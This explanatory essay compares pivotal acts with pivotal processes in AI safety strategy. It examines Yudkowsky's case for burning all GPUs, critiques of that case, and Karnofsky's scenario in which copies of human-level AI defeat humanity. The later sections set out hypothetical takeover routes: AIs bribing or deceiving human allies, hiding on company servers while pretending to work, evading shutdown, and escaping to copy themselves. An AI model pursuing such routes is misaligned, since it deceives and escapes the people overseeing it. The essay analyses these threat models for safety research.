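# Pivotal acts and pivotal processes, and how the choice depends on the AI capability required

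## The question and its terms

In AI safety, a *pivotal act* is a single large action, by one person, institution or AI system, that ends the danger of someone else building an AI that destroys the world. A *pivotal process* reaches comparable safety through separate steps by many states, companies and other institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea of the pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who thinks no laboratory should plan to carry out a pivotal act alone, proposed the pivotal process in 2022 as the better aim. Both believe advanced AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about who should prevent it and how.

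Critch illustrates the disagreement with a worldwide shutdown system. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is made much harder to break into, and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters can disable any hardware that seems to be running an AI outside human control. One laboratory could build this system with the help of its own AI and impose it on everyone else, which Critch calls a pivotal act. Alternatively, some states and companies could design the emitters while others install them, each in its own jurisdiction, over years. Critch calls this a pivotal process, even though the resulting equipment could be identical.

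### The vocabulary

A *pivotal outcome* is the changed world that either a pivotal act or a pivotal process would produce, with humanity on a safer course. Critch wants such an outcome too, but he objects to one agent producing all of it.

Critch's contrast between pivotal acts and pivotal processes combines three things that usually occur together but don't have to: how many actors take part, how many steps they take, and whether the people affected agree. In the comments under his post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), for example, some readers speak of a "multilateral pivotal act", by which they mean the major governments jointly putting one effective measure in place. That would involve many actors and a good deal of consent, but it could still be a single step. The act Critch attacks is unilateral and forcible, and he defines "forcible" broadly, to cover any method that violates, or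 threatens to violate, private property or public communication norms. This covers hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, using tiny robots to find and wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, and demonstrating such powers and then offering to bargain. He even includes machine-written media campaigns that get competitors closed down by legal means.

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" is stricter than it sounds. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on the explanatory website where he set out much of his vocabulary, reserves it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that readers should refuse to stretch, because people whose work matters less than they had hoped will look for some chain of causes that makes it relevant. For example, someone with an AI safety grant might write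 about unemployment among truck drivers, then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Even if each link holds, the paper leaves the danger from AI unchanged. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal by this standard either.

Arbital illustrates the standard with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

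The metaphor shows why the definition fits pivotal processes poorly. Forty cards worth one point each would also raise the odds from 50% to 90%, and a pivotal process is an attempt to collect enough of them. The concern in the Arbital entry is that most of the cards people offer are worth nothing, or that their effect is lost among a thousand other influences. That is a fair concern about any particular proposal, but it doesn't establish that small changes never add up. A successful process might resemble a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, which the entry lists as a borderline case.

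The word "pivotal" once had a wider sense. Until late 2021, Arbital used it for anything that settled the fate of the world, including an AI taking over the universe. The current entry calls the disasters existential catastrophes and uses "astronomically significant events" for disasters and rescues together. Most later discussion uses "pivotal" only for beneficial acts. Wrecking the world is presumably much easier than rescuing it, so readers can infer little about the easiest rescue from a claim about the easiest "pivotal event" in the old sense.

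The term "pivotal act" dates from 2015 and spread mainly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The post objects to people using the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replies that a delay does qualify if another plan makes use of it. If some other project would make the world safe provided humanity survives six years, then a six-year delay is enough. Another commenter would drop the term because he thinks it divides a continuous range of actions into two categories and encourages people to look for heroic deeds. He argues that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence, none of them heroic. A reply to him says that AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth path leads from the present to a good future without major, deliberate actions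 along the way. Their disagreement about the term is also a disagreement about whether to rely on pivotal acts or pivotal processes.

The ideal would be a *weak pivotal act*, which would use an AI strong enough to keep every other AI from destroying the world but too weak to be dangerous itself, whatever its goals. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without AI. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level), Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists. He reasons that the opponents of a shutdown are about as capable as its supporters, so the supporters would need a system that can work out things they cannot, and that no such system is harmless.

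He calls an AI *passively safe* if it is harmless because it is weak. A sponge is passively safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. At the other extreme, he compares an AI in the middle of a pivotal act to a reactor core that stays stable only while its operators actively maintain the design. MIRI has since published its own edition of *AGI Ruin*, which uses "pivotal use" instead of "pivotal act". Its claim about weak pivotal acts is otherwise almost word for word the same.

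An older term, *decisive strategic advantage*, means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to define it explicitly, in 2014. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because only a ruler has to withstand attacks.

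### The argument for acting alone

Written out in full, the case for a unilateral pivotal act has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Someone will build an AI able to destroy the world.
2. Others will soon be able to build one as well.
3. Some of those others will be careless.
4. No coalition will stop the careless ones in time.
5. The first holder of such an AI can stop them with it.
6. Therefore the first holder must do so.

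People usually give a shorter version of the argument, and Critch reports hearing one from dozens of people. First, AGI could cause extinction unless its makers take great care to align it, that is, to get it to pursue what people actually want. Second, if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to build the means of destroying everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the first two steps, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. The shorter version goes straight from the danger to one laboratory's duty, and his change reopens the question of whether anyone else might act. The longer list addresses that question separately, in its fourth premise.

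Yudkowsky supports the early premises by pointing out that GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He therefore expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that progressively weaker actors, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, will follow. He thinks that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both came to a complete stop worldwide. His usual example of a careless actor was Facebook AI Research, the lab of the company now called Meta, because its leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

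The argument's strength depends largely on what "soon" means. Call the time between the first AI able to defeat humanity and the first such AI in careless hands the *lag*. Yudkowsky mentions six months, a year, two years and three years. He gives no calculation for any of these figures, and they read as illustrations. Governments that could do nothing useful in six months might do a great deal in ten years, so the fourth premise's pessimism about coalitions depends on the length of the lag.

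The fifth premise also requires the first holder's AI to be aligned, or at least aligned well enough to do this one job without killing the people it is meant to protect. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks laboratories are not on course to manage even that. *AGI Ruin* therefore describes what a rescue would require, without predicting that one will succeed. His usual benchmark for the capability required is an AI that could burn every GPU in the world, which he describes as a mild overestimate.

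Some people mean the "must" in the conclusion literally. Critch says he has met at least a dozen who, when he pressed them, held that shutting down other laboratories by force was the only morally right thing for an AGI laboratory to do. He says he has met many others who talk about melting chip factories and then say they were joking.

### Two capabilities

The premises use "can" for two different abilities. At the start of the argument, the AI can destroy the world. Later, it can stop other people from building another AI like it. These abilities may require different levels of power and arrive at different times, though writers often assume that an AI would gain both at once.

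The *dominance threshold* is the capability sufficient to defeat the rest of humanity. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* offers a usable sense of "defeat", in which AIs could leave all of us "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He leaves out anything subtler, such as manipulation that leaves people worse informed. The *prevention threshold* is the capability sufficient to stop all other actors from building a dangerous AI.

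Prevention might take more capability than killing everyone, because an attacker who wants everyone dead doesn't need to be selective. A laboratory that wants to stop its rivals has to find all of them, leave the rest of the population unharmed, and keep new projects from starting for as long as the danger lasts. But prevention might also take less, because AI developers are a tiny part of humanity, and whoever had the world's governments on their side could close them down without fighting an army.

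A reader of Critch's post argued strongly for the first view. He asked what a laboratory would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Every government on Earth would regard it as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself, he argued, and countries would then rebuild the chip factories. He concluded that a pivotal act requires, at a minimum, an AI able to defeat every military in the world, which would mean that prevention requires at least as much capability as dominance. Another commenter doubted that military strength was strictly necessary. He suggested AI-written propaganda, or nanomachines (machines on a molecular scale) that destroy GPUs, resist eradication and do very little else, though he meant these as examples of a range of possibilities, not as serious plans. The first reader's conclusion assumes that the laboratory acts without permission and that governments oppose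 it. It leaves open how much capability a laboratory would need if states agreed with its aim.

Yudkowsky's denial of weak pivotal acts commits him to the claim that no AI reaches the prevention threshold while it is still passively safe. If he is wrong, somebody could remove the danger before any single system was able to cause it. But if prevention requires much more capability than dominance does, then for some period there will be AIs that could kill everyone and none that could protect anyone from the next one.

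### Two assumptions about what dominance takes

Where the dominance threshold lies is itself in dispute, and two pictures of it run through the literature.

One requires *vastly superhuman AI*, a system that can do things no human organisation could work out how to do. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that designs and deploys nanotechnology, which he presents as a lower bound on how such a system could kill everyone. Writers with this picture tend to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI, because weak systems will have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong ones will be well outside the human range.

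The other picture is a *human-level collective*, a very large population of AIs working together, each about as able as a skilled person. Karnofsky argues that such a population could defeat humanity without any member being a genius, because it could come to rival human civilisation in size and resources. He is writing about AIs that turn against people, whereas a laboratory hoping to use a collective for a pivotal act would need a population that large on its own side. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a recent version of the idea in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A worker that fast is not human-level in every respect, so his version is partway to the superhuman picture.

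The two assumptions concern what is enough to defeat humanity, not what developers will build. A world could easily contain human-level collectives first and vastly superhuman systems later, and the order and timing matter a great deal. A critic of *The Problem* argued in the comments that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman, the superhuman systems will arrive in a world crucially different from ours, because the human-level ones will already be at work in it.

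The first five premises of the six-step argument could all be true in one of these pictures while the fourth or fifth is false in the other. If the AI is vastly superhuman, its first holder has, by definition, abilities that no government can match or perhaps even understand. If it is a human-level collective, the first holder can do more work and do it faster, but only the kinds of work that people already know how to do, and rivals and states may have large collectives of their own within the lag.

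## Burning all GPUs, an act that needs vastly superhuman AI

The best-known argument for a pivotal act assumes vastly superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points published in June 2022, makes the case for a pivotal act in points 1 to 7 and point 9. People usually quote only the conclusion, so readers don't see that some of the steps are much stronger than others.

### From the game of Go to nanotechnology

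Point 1 is about AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. After about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games, it had surpassed everything people had learned about Go. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed limits AGI. That seems right, but AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly and at little expense, under fixed rules. Its success is weak evidence about how fast an AI would improve at work where each attempt takes weeks and costs money.

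People still dispute how quickly AI will pass through the human range. In April 2026, a critic revisiting the list pointed out that AI companies already use their models heavily in AI research but haven't yet seen the sharp jump in capability Yudkowsky expected. A defender answered that the models still can't judge their own work over long periods, so the need for human supervision is delaying the jump for now.

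In point 2, the claim about dominance, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with internet access that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds nanomachines. These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. An AI that could do this could also, in principle, use its nanomachines to destroy computer chips, which is why Yudkowsky treats the power to destroy and the power to rescue as nearly the same thing.

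In point 3, he adds that people get only one try. He calls an AI dangerous if an unaligned version of it would kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. His first example is an AI that is able and authorised to build nanotechnology, but others are less spectacular. They include an AI that can break into the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines, and one that can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them. An AI could therefore become dangerous well before it could burn any GPUs.

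### The time limit

Point 4 is the argument from Section 1 that restraint by the large developers would only delay the danger. Yudkowsky allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress, and MIRI now campaigns for a treaty to bring about a halt.

He treats a mere delay as a failure, though he grants that time has some value. He writes in the preamble to the list that none of the problems would be impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks that without retries, even unlimited time would leave humanity in great danger, because the first serious attempt would have to succeed.

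Point 5 deals with people who propose using AI only for some safe task. Yudkowsky says one of two things is almost always wrong with such a proposal. Sometimes the task requires an AI that is not passively safe. More often, doing the task would leave the next laboratory free to destroy the world anyway. His estimates of how soon that would happen are scattered through the list:

| Point | Interval | What happens at the end of it |
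|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two years | Five more actors are able to destroy the world |
| 5 | Six months | Facebook AI Research catches up with the leader and destroys the world |
| 6 | Six months, or three years | Somebody else destroys the world |
| 7 | Six months | Facebook AI Research destroys the world |
| 7 | A year | An open-source group does so, if somebody has stopped Facebook |
| 11 | Two years | The next AGI project does so |

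Only some of these intervals measure the lag. The figure in point 4 counts actors who *could* destroy the world, however careful they are, whereas the Facebook figures assume a careless actor. The range is also wide, with Yudkowsky giving both six months and three years in one sentence. The difference matters little to him because he expects no coalition to use the extra time well.

### How much power the act requires

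In point 6, Yudkowsky concludes that whoever has AGI while only one or a few actors have it must use it for a pivotal act. He says that his benchmark, burning all GPUs, isn't a plan. He believes that every real candidate lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without losing respectability. So he picked an act that he can honestly tell anyone outraged by it he doesn't advocate, because it is a mild overestimate of what a pivotal act requires. He adds that the overestimate has to be real, because if burning GPUs were the smallest act that worked, it would be the right answer and he couldn't deny wanting it.

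In 2021 he had given the technical reason for disowning it, in the comments on his published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The nanomachines would have to move through the open air all over the Earth and find every GPU farm without harming people or vital infrastructure. He wrote that aligning an AI to do that would be much harder than aligning one for the easiest pivotal act he could see, which he didn't specify.

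The argument has a gap because the list uses burning all GPUs as a benchmark without naming the act whose difficulty it is meant to gauge, and describes the difference between the two only as "mild". If the easiest pivotal act needs nearly as much power as burning every GPU, most of what follows in the list holds, but if it needs far less, the list hasn't shown that the act requires vastly superhuman AI.

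*Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, another writer's condensed version of the list, originally included burning all GPUs as an illustration. A commenter who wanted a text fit for technology executives and military leaders urged the writer to cut the entire section on pivotal acts as "wildly inappropriate" for such readers. The writer kept the section, which he considered a key part of the original, but removed the GPU example.

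Yudkowsky also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals. He asks how a proposal would help align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He says that usually either the system in the proposal couldn't do anything so powerful, or it could but the proposal wouldn't be enough to align it.

In point 9, Yudkowsky compares an AI this powerful to a reactor core and says that only its design would keep it from killing everybody. Its builders also can't rehearse the act. AlphaZero could lose any number of games while it learned, but, as Yudkowsky writes in point 11, "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people would notice. The AI would have to learn its skills on safe, inexpensive tasks and then apply them correctly to a task unlike any of those, while still behaving well.

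### The case against weak pivotal acts

All of this would be unnecessary if a weak pivotal act existed, but Point 7 denies that one does. Yudkowsky doesn't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to a dilemma. Any act that would stop every other AGI project either requires an AI that can work out things its makers could not, in which case the AI is not passively safe, or is something the makers could do today without AI. They obviously can't do it today, since their opponents are about as capable as they are.

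AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an apparent counterexample to the claim that such a powerful AI can't be passively safe. Yudkowsky himself mentions it in point 2. It does something biologists had been unable to do, and nobody fears that it will take over the world, so an AI can evidently be superhuman at one narrow skill and still be harmless.

Yudkowsky's reply would presumably come from point 8, which says that skills spread. Nobody can build a system that drives only red cars, because anything that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This reply is convincing for burning GPUs, because the AI would have to plan over a long period, act in places its makers had never seen, and outwit people who were hiding their chips. An AI that can do all that can do plenty of other things. The reply is less convincing for an act in which a narrow system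 supplies one missing piece and people do the rest. Yudkowsky's main argument against that possibility is that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. The search took place in one small community, so its failure is real but not very strong evidence.

The other half of the dilemma is the claim that people could already accomplish whatever a passively safe AI could, because an AI that can't out-think us adds nothing decisive. But people often fail at things they understand well because they have too few workers or too little time. An AI that thought no better than its makers could still supply a great deal of labour, though AI labour on that scale might no longer be passively safe.

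This half of the argument also treats the opposition as fixed. If some of the people who now refuse to stop changed their minds, the rest would be easier to stop, even without a stronger AI. Yudkowsky's example is deploying GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He says this would be "cool" and that Facebook would still destroy the world six months later. He is probably right about Twitter, but the example is weak, and rejecting it doesn't rule out better ones, such as using AI to help governments check whether other governments are keeping an agreement.

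States already have enormous destructive power. In one discussion of the term "pivotal act", commenters considered a nuclear strike on every chip factory in the world. This would be an atrocity, and nobody there proposed it as a good idea, but it requires no AI. Today the world lacks a humane and lasting way to stop AI development, and somebody with both the means and the will to use it. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't solve the problem now is as much about politics as about ability.

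### Rebuilding the chips

Burning the world's GPUs wouldn't permanently deprive AI developers of computing power. Section 1 covers the objection that countries would rebuild their factories, and readers have also raised technical objections. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, though less efficiently. Chip designers could study what the nanomachines attack and produce an AI chip that the nanomachines fail to recognise. Developers could also spread a computation over many small computers. If the rule were instead to destroy every device above a certain computing power, the threshold one commenter suggested would need an exception for human brains.

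One commenter described the choice as a curve, on which destroying more computers stops AI development for longer but also does more damage to the rest of the economy, since people use the same machines to run supply chains and do ordinary work. At the extreme, destroying all computers stops AI for good but also ends much of modern life.

Yudkowsky answers this by including the aftermath in the act. In the 2021 comments he described nanomachines that melt the GPU farms and also prevent anybody from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until someone chose to lift the restriction, so it would count as pivotal, unlike a brief and costly interruption. He also said that the difficulty of any pivotal act includes the difficulty of keeping the situation from collapsing immediately afterwards.

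This answers the objection by making the act much bigger. The laboratory must now police the world's computers for as long as the danger lasts, against the will of any government that disagrees. Some readers find this alarming in itself and mention the risk of a permanent totalitarian state. One defender replied that a powerful AGI wouldn't need the prisons and executions that human dictatorships depend on. In the defender's view, trying to build a forbidden AI would be as futile as fighting gravity, and people would otherwise live as they pleased. Even if that is right, somebody would still decide what was forbidden, and nobody else could overrule them.

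Yudkowsky conceded that if an AI could safely send nanomachines to find and melt every GPU, it probably wouldn't be much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to. For this act, then, the prevention threshold is at least as high as the dominance threshold.

### Factories, parts and time

Someone who works on hardware and software objects, in a comment on Critch's 2022 post, that intelligence isn't the main constraint. He estimates that thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the total effort on the systems he had worked on. The rest went into building them, finding out why they didn't work, and rebuilding them. A superhuman AI might design a nanomachine in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the machines that make it.

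He writes that standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took more than a year during it. A chip spends about 14 to 24 weeks in production. No factory is automated enough for an AI to take it over and make something else, because people still bring in the raw materials, adjust the equipment and assemble the parts. If one round of building and testing takes 12 to 15 weeks, a laboratory with a six-month lag gets about two rounds, and one with a three-year lag gets ten or more.

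The commenter is just as doubtful about sabotage by software, though it looks faster. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, was apparently the work of two states that knew their target in detail, and by his estimate it destroyed perhaps 10% of the machines. Centrifuges also spin fast enough to tear themselves apart, which GPUs do not. A worm that only disabled GPUs would not affect the spares in storage.

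Another commenter told him to think of nanotechnology as a form of life. Living cells copy themselves from common ingredients without a factory, so a laboratory would need to make only the first nanomachine. Yudkowsky's mail-order protein scenario relies on this idea. The objector accepted that the idea was elegant but pointed out that someone still had to make the first one. He said that even with a complete production line, Pfizer was aiming to cut the time for a batch of its mRNA vaccine from 15 weeks to 8.

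The objection is a good one, but as its author says, a hostile AI would have to go through the same construction as a helpful one. If construction takes time *T* and a careless rival's AI starts *L* later, the first laboratory finishes at *T* and the rival's AI at *L + T*. The first laboratory therefore stays ahead by *L* however long construction takes. Two things weaken this argument. A hostile AI doesn't have to spare anybody, so it might find a cruder method with a shorter *T*. And if *T* is a year or more, the laboratory can't keep its work secret, because it will be ordering billions of dollars' worth of equipment and its technicians will talk.

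### Seizure by a state

A government that notices such a project would probably intervene. A commenter on the Ngo conversation asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government, or a coalition of them, to back the team that melted the GPUs. Without that backing, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AGI and force the team to use it for other purposes.

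Yudkowsky largely agreed. Even if someone had solved alignment, he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out the act "in anything like the current world". He didn't believe that the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, would knowingly go along with any pivotal act, though he expected them to keep making their AI more powerful until it destroyed the world by accident. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He called getting into position a further, sociological problem. It looked to him "a lot less impossible" than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it.

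The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough. Larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI and its makers, and a small state that had just destroyed so much of other people's valuable property would face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure. Someone replied that Singapore would look much less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt any object in the world. That is true once the nanomachines work, but it doesn't protect the project during the months spent building them, when it has a secret worth stealing but no weapon yet.

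The exchange weakens the premise that the first holder of a powerful AI can use it to stop everyone else. By Yudkowsky's own account, the holder needs, besides the technical ability, either a government's consent or enough power to ignore all governments. A laboratory that already had working nanomachines could perhaps act without consent. Any other laboratory would have to seek consent through political persuasion.

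### How much time the act buys

Even a successful act might not gain much time, though commenters who discussed bombing chip factories disagreed about this. One thought the world would be different ten years later but not obviously better. Another replied that if he expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, and he would certainly call that pivotal.

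According to a different argument, time pressure could come from inside the winning project. In this scenario, an AI permanently shuts down every rival, perhaps with the authority of the UN Security Council. The people in charge must then quickly launch a second AI to act independently on everyone's behalf, so they have very little time to choose its goal. They choose one with an unnoticed flaw, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations, contentedly and without objecting. So removing competitors doesn't remove every reason to hurry. But the danger arises only if the second AI has to be launched quickly, and people who could enforce a ban on AI for as long as they liked seem free to wait.

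Other readers would have the first laboratory use its AGI for more alignment research before attempting anything drastic. The writer Scott Alexander argued against waiting too long, though he agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act. He argued that a laboratory able to destroy every competing project can infer that its rivals are probably close behind, that AI is improving fast, and that regulation has been too weak, since it didn't stop the laboratory itself. The laboratory then has to weigh the risk that its own AI is unaligned if it acts now against the risk that someone else builds an unaligned AI while it waits. Alexander saw no obvious reason why laboratories would be biased in making this comparison. That seems too generous, since a team that has just won such a race would be inclined to think well of its own AI.

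### How DeepMind's researchers rated the claim

In 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, published the views of eight members of its alignment team under the title *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They rated their agreement with each point on Yudkowsky's list. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four they disagreed with most. The table counts only the ratings that came with a written comment, so its rows don't add up to eight.

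| Claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. A very weak system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. No weak pivotal act exists | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9. The AI must operate at a dangerous level | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are tiny. According to the post itself, the form was also flawed because people often agreed with a claim as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered, and a single rating couldn't record both.

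In their comments, all three people who agreed that no weak pivotal act exists attached a condition. One agreed if "pivotal act" meant a single powerful move, another if the aim was to prevent any other AGI from ever existing, and the third with caveats about cooperation. They accepted Yudkowsky's argument within his framing but doubted that the framing was right. The team thought that somebody must end the period of acute danger, but it rejected the assumption that a few actors would do so with one unilateral action.

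One respondent mostly agreed that a pivotal act is necessary but thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another suggested that people could end the danger without an AGI. The strongest critic expected a tiny group to want the dangerous AI and the vast majority of people to support not building it, whereas Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group that has to save the world from everyone else. In that case, an AGI would be better used to improve regulation and explain the risks to people than to carry out a pivotal act.

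There was a similar disagreement about whether people could check an AI's work. Point 30 of the list is that no output a human can check is powerful enough to save the world. One of the DeepMind researchers disagreed, arguing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, a laboratory might be able to use a powerful AI's plan without having to trust the AI. This looks optimistic for a GPU-burning nanomachine. A defender of Yudkowsky guessed in 2026 that people would need months or years to understand such a design well enough to be sure that it attacked only GPUs and not, for example, the AI's own off switch. With a lag of six months, they would have to release it before they finished checking it. A draft treaty, or a method of detecting secret data centres, would be much easier to check.

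Krakovna later wrote that she hadn't repeated the survey, but expected that the team's overall views were similar or that the team perhaps disagreed with Yudkowsky even more. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation herself.

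## A population of human-level AIs that could defeat humanity

Holden Karnofsky argued in June 2022 that AI could defeat humanity even if everything in the last section about nanomachines is wrong. He made the argument in the Cold Takes essay that supplied Section 1's definition of defeat. He sets aside whether AIs would ever turn on people and asks who would win if, for some odd reason, all of them did and they cooperated.

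The usual account of how AI could defeat humanity relies on superintelligence. Bostrom imagined an AI that could improve its own design, hack software worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune and develop weapons that no army could resist. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is one version. Karnofsky doesn't dispute this argument, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He supposes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. One such AI would worry nobody, so his argument is about how many there would be.

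### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards. A developer that has just trained a model therefore has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Say that training takes *C* FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that a running copy needs *F* FLOP per second. The same amount of computing would then run copies for *C / F* seconds in total. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

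copy-years = *C* / (*F* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Karnofsky took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. In his notes, *C* is 10³⁰ and *F* is 10¹⁴, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million copy-years. He describes this as several hundred million copies running for a year each, and compares it to more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate the labour, because a copy works all 8,760 hours in a year and a person with an ordinary job works about 2,000. One copy-year therefore equals more than four years of a person's work.

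Karnofsky says he chose figures that suit an early arrival, around 2036, and that Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger population at a later date. That is true, but both of his inputs raise the count for 2036. His *C* is ten times the computing that Cotra's report expects anyone to have by then, and his *F* is a tenth of its central estimate. The table shows how much these inputs change the count, and what the count would be if *C* were closer to the size of a present-day training run.

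| Inputs | *C* (FLOP) | *F* (FLOP per second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Cotra's central figures for 2036 | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| A recent training run, with Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

The second row isn't quite fair to Karnofsky, because 10²⁹ FLOP may be too little to train a human-level AI. One of the report's methods gives even 10³⁰ FLOP only about a 30% chance of being enough.

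The third row uses a recent outside estimate for the largest training runs, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of the figure Karnofsky assumed. The population shrinks in proportion, to 160,000, about the size of one big technology company's staff. A group that size might do a lot of harm, but it wouldn't outnumber humanity.

That figure is only a rough guide. It combines the size of a real training run with a guess about how much compute a human-level AI would need to run, and such an AI may need a quite different amount of training. If it needed only 10¹² FLOP per second to run, the same training compute would yield 16 million copy-years. The hardware can also be used to run copies after training. Under the original estimate, if training took three months, the same machines could run about 640,000 copies at once for as long as someone paid for the electricity. A large developer also owns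 more hardware than it uses for any single run.

In the LessWrong discussion of the Cold Takes essay, a commenter who was suspicious of Karnofsky's number checked it another way. If a developer spends as much on running a language model as it spent on training it, the model will produce roughly as much text as it learned from, within a factor of ten. GPT-3 learned from a large part of the text on the internet, so a human-level model trained that way could write something like another internet's worth of text. This largely persuaded the commenter that the population would be formidable. But he expected developers to run short of text before computing power. He thought the population would then stop growing and its members would get smarter, unless developers found a substitute such as data generated by the models. If he is right, Karnofsky's scenario gradually turns into the superhuman one.

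### Money, allies and a safe place

Karnofsky's population starts at several hundred million copies. They could earn money, for example by trading or writing software, and use it to rent more hardware. They could also research how to run more copies on the hardware they already had. He thinks this could quickly bring the population into the billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

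His figures make the first step believable. They imply that running one copy for a year takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have cost a little over $30,000 at 2021 prices of about a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP. A good software engineer in the United States earns far more than that. Each new copy would pay for itself until competition from the copies lowered wages or their demand for chips raised the price of computing.

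People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky admits that this makes things harder for the AIs, and he discusses in an appendix how they might get around it. They would need what he calls an AI headquarters, a place where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might buy or rent one for them after being bribed, deceived, threatened, or honestly promised good treatment once the AIs had won. To the authorities it would look like any other private property. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on a company's servers and pretend to be doing the company's work. If armies already relied on AI to operate drones, the AIs might be able to defend some territory outright or strike a deal with a government.

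Once the AIs had such a place, Karnofsky thinks, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries that could do some damage in return. People might also still be unsure how serious the threat was. Meanwhile the AIs would accumulate weapons or break into other people's computers, until AIs everywhere could join in at once. He compares this to a civil war, in which a discontented population mostly avoids hopeless uprisings, then moves very fast when it sees a chance. He expects warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time.

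Running very few AIs wouldn't remove the danger either. Karnofsky uses a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", to describe a world with plenty of computers and hardly any AIs running on them. A single AI that escaped in such a world could copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money.

People could have thought of every step, and rebels, criminals and intelligence services have done most of them on a smaller scale. But the appendix is a list of possibilities, which Karnofsky calls speculative, and he doesn't estimate how long any step would take or how likely it is to work. He bases his confidence on a comparison with humans. If an enormous and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, he argues, people ought to worry.

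### Amodei's country of geniuses

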